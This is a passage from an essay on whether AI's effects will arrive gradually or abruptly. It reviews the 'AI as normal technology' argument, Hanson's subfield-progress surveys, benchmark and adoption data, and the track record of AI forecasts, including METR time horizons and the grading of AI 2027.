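Even a sudden jump in ability might change the world slowly. When Max More proposed his "surge" in 1998, he granted that superintelligence might appear abruptly but denied that everything would change within weeks. A superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of others to achieve anything. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

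The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this idea in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, not that it is trivial, and they compare it with the industrial revolution. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises their view as saying that adoption, not innovation, determines the pace of change. In a slide presentation on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered "Over decades" to the question of how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold.

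Narayanan updated the argument in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divided the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with the products, and organisations change their structure. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

His main example is electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced that engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when they realised that each machine could have power wherever it stood, so they could arrange the factory around the flow of work. That took about 40 years and also required new training, new ways of hiring and firing, and new labour laws.

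The comparison is imperfect because people had to work out how to rearrange factories for electric motors, whereas an AI system might help plan the changes its own use requires. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Both would shorten the delay but not remove it, because customers, workers and courts would still need time to accept the results.

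*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects could arrive gradually at first and then speed up. Narayanan partly concedes this, and now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Slow adoption so far can't rule out such a discontinuity.

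It is also hard to say what evidence would count against a view this broad. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. It also criticises readers who came to accept the thesis because GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed them. One product is very weak evidence of the course of a technology, so one impressive product shouldn't convert anyone to the opposite view either. A fair test has to follow the same abilities and the same firms over time.

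### Who has said "centuries"

Most defenders of the gradual view don't expect machines to lag behind us for centuries. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades, though Kelly gave no date. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) that machines might need 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people.

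Two people in this debate did speak of centuries. In the same article, Hanson said that computers as capable as the brain were two to four centuries away, though they might come within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as humans to take well over 100 years, and "Maybe many hundred years". A year later, in an informal survey published in a Packt book, he guessed 2200, the latest of 18 guesses. Kurzweil's guess of 2029 was the earliest.

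Hanson based his figure on evidence about uneven progress. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he began asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He asked about each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it around its successes. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, it needs another 20(1 − f)/f years to reach human-level ability.

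| Subfield and year of the answer | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | less than 1% | more than 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | already past human level | none |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys many rules at once, such as a school timetable. Taken literally, the table implies that machines would be better than people at making timetables but worse at picking things up for two thousand years. Hanson concluded that, if the pace stayed the same, human-level AI was probably a century or more away, and perhaps "a great many centuries".

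The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate of progress. Suppose a field's performance doubles every four years, and human level is 640 times its starting point. After 20 years, performance has risen from 1 to 32, which is about 5% of the distance. The formula gives another 380 years, but if performance keeps doubling every four years, the field will reach human level in about 17. Hanson did ask whether progress was speeding up, and most early respondents said it wasn't. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, found only one researcher who had noticed acceleration. But Hanson kept adding answers until 2017, and three of the last four reported acceleration, in big data, language and robotics.

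The answers also came from about 15 people Hanson happened to meet, and each had to estimate progress as a fraction of what human-level AI would require, though nobody had ever reached that level. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* adds that a few subfields might reach human level long before the others, and that some important subfields might not exist yet.

Language provides the clearest test of the extrapolation. The 2013 answer implied that machines would reach human level around 2093, but according to Narayanan, machine translation was close to human parity by about 2017. In 2012, Hanson had been impressed by a program that wrote sentences about short videos, although human judges found only 26.7% of its sentences true. Today's chatbots routinely write such descriptions. The extrapolation was wrong by decades in a field that became central to AI, and it is too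 early to tell whether its prediction for robotic grasping was wrong too.

Hanson's long delay doesn't imply gradual effects either. He told IEEE Spectrum that once computers match brains, the economy might double every month, a change as big as the one from farming to industry. A person can therefore expect centuries of uneven progress followed by a sudden change.

### The profile of current systems

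Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured the unevenness of language models. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, using a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so it would not retain what it was taught from one day to the next.

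The total score doesn't show all of the unevenness. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a model that outdid every living mathematician would score no higher in mathematics than one that matched a good student. The test also covers only thinking, so a system with 100 points might still be unable to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

Narayanan thinks the memory problem involves more than forgetting facts. A person who sleeps on a problem may find a better way of representing it. Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI systems still couldn't improve their representations like this. He suspects this ability is important for creativity, but he presented that as a hypothesis that needs testing.

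His research group has also measured unevenness within a single skill. Suppose one AI agent always completes the same 70% of the tasks in a test and always fails the rest, while another has a 70% chance of completing any task on any attempt. The tests he examined give both agents the same score. An employer could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second has less than a 3% chance of completing ten tasks in a row, whichever tasks the employer picks.

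The difference also affects prediction. A user who has learned which tasks the consistent agent can do will predict every result correctly. For the inconsistent agent, her best forecast is 70% each time, which gives an average squared error of 0.21, little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Uneven abilities are therefore compatible with good forecasts, provided that the agent keeps succeeding and failing at the same tasks.

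### How long the gaps have lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4, a demanding set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how fast a gap in machines' abilities can close. When it was launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By then Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the collection, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. The two percentages therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the errors can't account for most of the rise.

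ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into simple game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports two scores for Astra. On 3 September it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

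The 37-point gap between those two scores came entirely from the software around the model. A model that seems to lack an ability may therefore lack only the right software, which engineers can build much faster than a new kind of AI. A profile of a model's abilities can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

One of these gaps closed in 14 months and the other in less than six. Researchers had chosen both kinds of problem because machines were bad at them. But a computer can check the answers to both, and Narayanan argues that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers. For example, a computer can check a program's speed and efficiency, but nobody has a clear test of creativity.

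He described an experiment that avoids this limitation. Agents get a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning question that researchers have answered in a paper that isn't public yet. The agents can't look up the answer, and people who have thought about the question for months can judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on their own, but the original researchers rejected both results. One of the cases came out much the same with another company's model. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit Narayanan's distinction.

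Reliability has also improved slowly. Narayanan's group found that the reliability of models from three leading companies rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically. The reliability measure covers consistency, the ability to cope with small changes in the environment, the ability to detect one's own mistakes, and whether a failure does lasting damage. At that pace, agents would take four to eight years to become reliable enough for a job that needs 20 points more than they have now.

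Machines have closed some gaps in months and may need years for others. None of this evidence suggests centuries, though it doesn't rule out a long lag in some ability that nobody has learned to measure. *The AI Progress Paradox* jokes that people confidently predict AI won't do something for a long time, and then it does it "like three days later". The paper still treats artificial general intelligence as decades away, because doing well on a series of tests isn't the same as doing a whole job.

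### A lag in ability and a lag in use

Adoption moves at a different speed. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and other reports based on the US Census Bureau's business survey. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. The survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count as much as one that has rebuilt its business around AI agents.

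Larger companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Some of the delay comes from habit rather than weakness in the technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the first one appeared. Within days of the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the share rose to 7%. A lag in use can therefore shrink suddenly when a company removes the step that caused it, which in this case was having to choose the model.

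In other cases, adoption looks slow because AI's abilities lag in ways that tests don't show. Narayanan's group suspected that people who try AI at work and get little from it know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. Reliability is the concern they mention most often. Thompson, a journalist who admires the "normal technology" essay, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate".

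Software engineering shows both lags. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that the engineers understand well enough to take responsibility for. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, engineers would finish at most 1.5 times as much. Measured output is consistent with this limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

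Employment has moved even less than output in some of the occupations where AI is strongest. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that machines would soon make radiologists unnecessary. Radiologists adopted AI, but their numbers grew, partly because cheaper scans led to more scanning. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable over a decade in which machines translated almost as well as people. But averages can hide losses among some workers. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

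The gradual view is therefore right about how AI has been used so far, but much less right about what it can do. This makes the next few years harder to predict. If models can already do much more than firms use them for, the economy could change a great deal without further progress in AI, as Narayanan expects it to over a couple of decades.

### One decisive lead

The main reply to the gradual view is that a lead in a single field may be enough, even though machines' abilities are uneven. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would start a process of self-improvement that would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Such a system could be poor at translation or plumbing as long as it was good at AI research, because its successors could then work on its weaknesses. If this argument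 is right, Hanson's median subfield doesn't matter, because the outcome depends on how soon machines master AI research.

Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that it doesn't automatically lead to humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy or superintelligence. He treats these as four separate ideas, none of which implies another. "An AI system that built its successor" could describe a system that tried thousands of small changes to a design and kept those that worked, as programs have done for years, or one that replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Companies that announce this goal don't always say which they mean.

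He also points out that superintelligence would meet obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials. Kelly had called the neglect of such obstacles "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a living cell. A simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out, and then somebody has to check in real time whether the omission mattered.

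These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a cure for ageing would arrive within a week of the first superintelligence. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the worry about a decisive lead, because some fields have few such obstacles. In 1945, nuclear physics had no use in most of the economy, and reorganising offices or farms could not have hastened or delayed it. The atomic bomb took years to build, but its effects did not require ordinary firms to adopt it. It was used in war three weeks after the first test, and relations between powerful states have depended on such bombs ever since.

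Narayanan and Kapoor expect few leads as large as that. They think people are already close to the limit of what can be done in many tasks, as they are in forecasting the weather a year ahead. In a 2025 essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. But in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. People were evidently further from the limit in persuasion than the comparison with weather suggests. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, though, so the original prediction may still hold.

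A lead also matters more if people hand over power along with the work. In IEEE Spectrum, Marcus worries less that machines will be too smart than that they will have too much power, since a president can do great damage whatever his IQ. Narayanan agrees that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe, even if the systems did what their makers wanted. He believes that policy can prevent it and that people who use AI as a tool can stay ahead of AI acting alone. Part of his gradual view is therefore a recommendation. People could bring about the future he describes by restricting what AI may do, but he gives no assurance about what will happen if they don't.

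### Is gradual change easier to foresee?

Brooks expects very slow progress but still thinks the future is unforeseeable. He told IEEE Spectrum that because humanlike machines are more than 100 years away and we don't know what the world will be like then, nobody can make sensible projections about how they will change it. He asked readers to imagine studying Turing's 1936 paper on computation and trying to predict from it how computers would change society 70 or 80 years later. A reader in 1936 would have had no chance, even though no superhuman mind intervened in those decades.

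Narayanan said that we can only speculate about how organisations will change around AI, the stage he considers most important. He guesses that programs may become so cheap that every team has software made for itself and software companies lose their purpose. As with electricity, the technology is easier to predict than how people will use it. A factory owner in 1890 could have predicted that electric motors would get better and cheaper, but he couldn't have inferred the assembly line from that.

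Gradual progress can also have abrupt effects. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks and machines master one every year. For 19 years the employer still needs a person, and may hire more people as the work gets cheaper. In the twentieth year the employer no longer needs anyone. Something like this happened to horses. Engines had been improving for two centuries when the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 25 million in the 1910s. By 1960 about 3 million were left. The decline took some forty years, so it was not sudden, but in 1910 the number of horses was still rising.

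Forecasters who extrapolate from employment figures for radiologists or translators run the same risk. The figures show that people are still needed for something, but not how many tasks remain to be automated before that need ends.

Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes. A government that reviews its laws every five years would have eight chances to revise them during a change that took 40 years, as the electrification of factories did, but none during a change that took two. Its initial forecast might be equally poor in both cases.

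## How well AI progress has been forecast

People have been forecasting AI progress for more than sixty years, and the dates given in many of their forecasts have passed. Humans did nearly all the research when those forecasts were made, so the forecasts provide the baseline that the weak unpredictability claim needs.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's squared error is usually called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Lower scores are better.

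| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest can be equally well calibrated and score 0.09.

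Checking calibration requires many forecasts with stated probabilities, and predictions about AI often don't include them. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Getting about half right could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the predicted events seemed beforehand.

Disagreement among forecasters guarantees some error, even before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%. Whatever happens, one will have a squared error of 0.64 and the other 0.04, for an average of 0.34. A forecast of 50%, the average of the two, would have a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two forecasts, and the same relationship holds for a group of any size. The group's average error therefore can't be smaller than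 the variance of its forecasts, but it can be large even when forecasters agree, because they may all be wrong.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His wording implies a probability above 50%, so his Brier score for this forecast is worse than 0.25.

Vinge was more careful. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years making claims about the next thirty, so in 1993 Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and the 2030 limit is still open. He based the forecast on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the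 brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Vinge's forecast fits this pattern, since the middle of his window was about 24 years away when he wrote. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. A predicted date that is always about twenty years away carries little information about AI. But this doesn't refute any particular forecast, because a twenty-year forecast would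 be correct if it were made twenty years before human-level AI arrived.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge also named signs that would show whether the Singularity was approaching. In his 1998 replies, he imagined a world in which it never came because of what he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the best software anyone can build improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each equal improvement takes ten times as much hardware as the last. He would bet on this outcome if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, but thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms.

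This sign appeared roughly on time. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the most capable AI systems since then have been networks that developers train instead of programming line by line. However, the sign doesn't separate Vinge's two worlds as neatly as he hoped, because the biological methods arrived together with diminishing returns. Under the scaling laws for language models, equal improvements require ever larger multiples of computing power, which resembles Murphy's Counterpoint.

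His second sign was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors, and it hasn't appeared. The lower employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI might be its beginning, but it is too recent and limited to count.

Vinge's third sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer be severely short of scientists and engineers. This has happened only partly, if at all. Anthropic's staff told METR in 2026 that AI mainly assisted their research and rarely contributed to it autonomously. Vinge also wrote in 1993 that ideas would spread ever faster, but that prediction is too vague to score.

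### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when there will be high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the combined answer gave a 50% chance within 37 years. A year later the group surveyed 2,778 researchers, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

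OpenAI released ChatGPT in the fourteen months between the two surveys, so respondents had good reason to change their minds. But a forecast about the 2050s that rested on firm evidence should rarely move so far so quickly. Part of the change may also come from the sample, since the second survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. Other participants in the same survey estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their 50% date was 2116, down from 2164. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, yet the two dates differ by 69 years. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers can't both be good estimates. Even with a fixed definition, the way of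 asking can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it.

The 2047 estimate is therefore best read as "some time this century, and sooner than researchers used to think". The averages also hide wide differences between individuals, which AI Impacts shows by plotting each person's answer. More information doesn't necessarily lead to agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

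Researchers' expectations also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. Company researchers can see unreleased models, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, so the split alone doesn't show who is better informed.

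### Forecasting tournaments

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a tournament that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised in 2021, in which professional forecasters gave probabilities on questions that would soon have answers. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% within a year, but it reached 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only about 10 percentage points. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest.

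The largest test of this kind began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in their fields and others superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 forecasting questions had known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that happened.

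| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. The same improvement in language models produced all four, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake that affected four answers.

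Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

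Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected smoother progress. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Yudkowsky put the probability of a gold by 2025 above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but a single event that both thought unlikely is weak evidence for his view of progress. A copy of the market page from 12 July 2025, days before the result, shows a probability of 45%, so traders were still unsure about gold even though an AI system had won silver the year before.

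Forecasters did better in a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
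| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's organisers raised some of the starting figures after OpenAI announced a new model, o3, so some respondents had an easier task than the table suggests. Even so, the forecasts of test scores were good. Forecasts of what AI would do in the world were much worse, with some too high and others too low. People who expected human-level machines soon were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

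In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The panel put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

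### METR's time horizon

Extending a trend requires a measure that works for many years. Most AI tests don't last that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this let METR combine three collections of mostly software tasks. One contains steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which experts can usefully spend eight hours.

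For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the probability that the model completes a task which takes a person time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58, which would make the model 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Anyone predicting when AI will do a month's work therefore has to say how often it must succeed.

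In January 2026 METR published revised measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*. On the new set of tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The doubling time was about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The choice of window makes a large difference to the forecast. The horizon must double about five times to get from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, which takes about 32 months at the slowest of these rates and less than 15 at the fastest. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but a 20% reduction delays the forecast by only about a month at the fastest rate. A longer window contains more data but includes models trained with older methods, while in a shorter one a lucky run of models may look like a trend.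 Several groups later settled on a doubling time of around four months.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Even below 16 hours, METR has so few long tasks that a handful of results can change an estimate greatly. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

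Forecasts of the time horizon hadn't failed. Progress may well have stayed on trend, but nobody could check without longer tasks. Longer tasks would help only briefly, because if the time horizon doubles every four months, tasks twice as long would be enough for only four more months. Somebody would also have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task to find out how long it takes.

The trend in time horizons is also hard to interpret. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially. The three forecasters therefore began to use other evidence as well, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

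### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario contains enough dates and numbers that the project could grade the first part in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged that most of the descriptions were on schedule and that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events of one year in the scenario would take about 18 months.

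The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the prediction was 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind the graph.

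The overall figure depends on the averaging method. AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. A plain average of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median would have been 84%, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters graded themselves, but they published their figures, so others can recalculate the result using a different average.

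Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecast, and that some team members placed it at about the 80th percentile for speed. The team should therefore have expected reality to be slower than the scenario, so a pace of 65% doesn't mean that they forecast badly.

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts moved in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because the team now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Honest forecasters should revise in both directions, but revisions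 of a year or more within a few months show that the evidence does little to narrow down the date.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were nearly right, according to a retrospective by Alexander that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms less than 4 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient.

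### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

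This bears directly on the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion, and most forecasters had not expected it so soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. They calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and all of them forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027.

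The evidence is weaker than the reaction to it might suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the limits METR described. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR would not rule out an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If 1.3 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is only about 1.24, and the August forecasts were reasonable. METR also saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind about it several times.

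Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster. If other companies withhold similar evidence, outsiders' forecasts could get worse even though insiders can still see what is happening.

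In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had already estimated in September a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and that people should have believed it. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Has foresight got worse?

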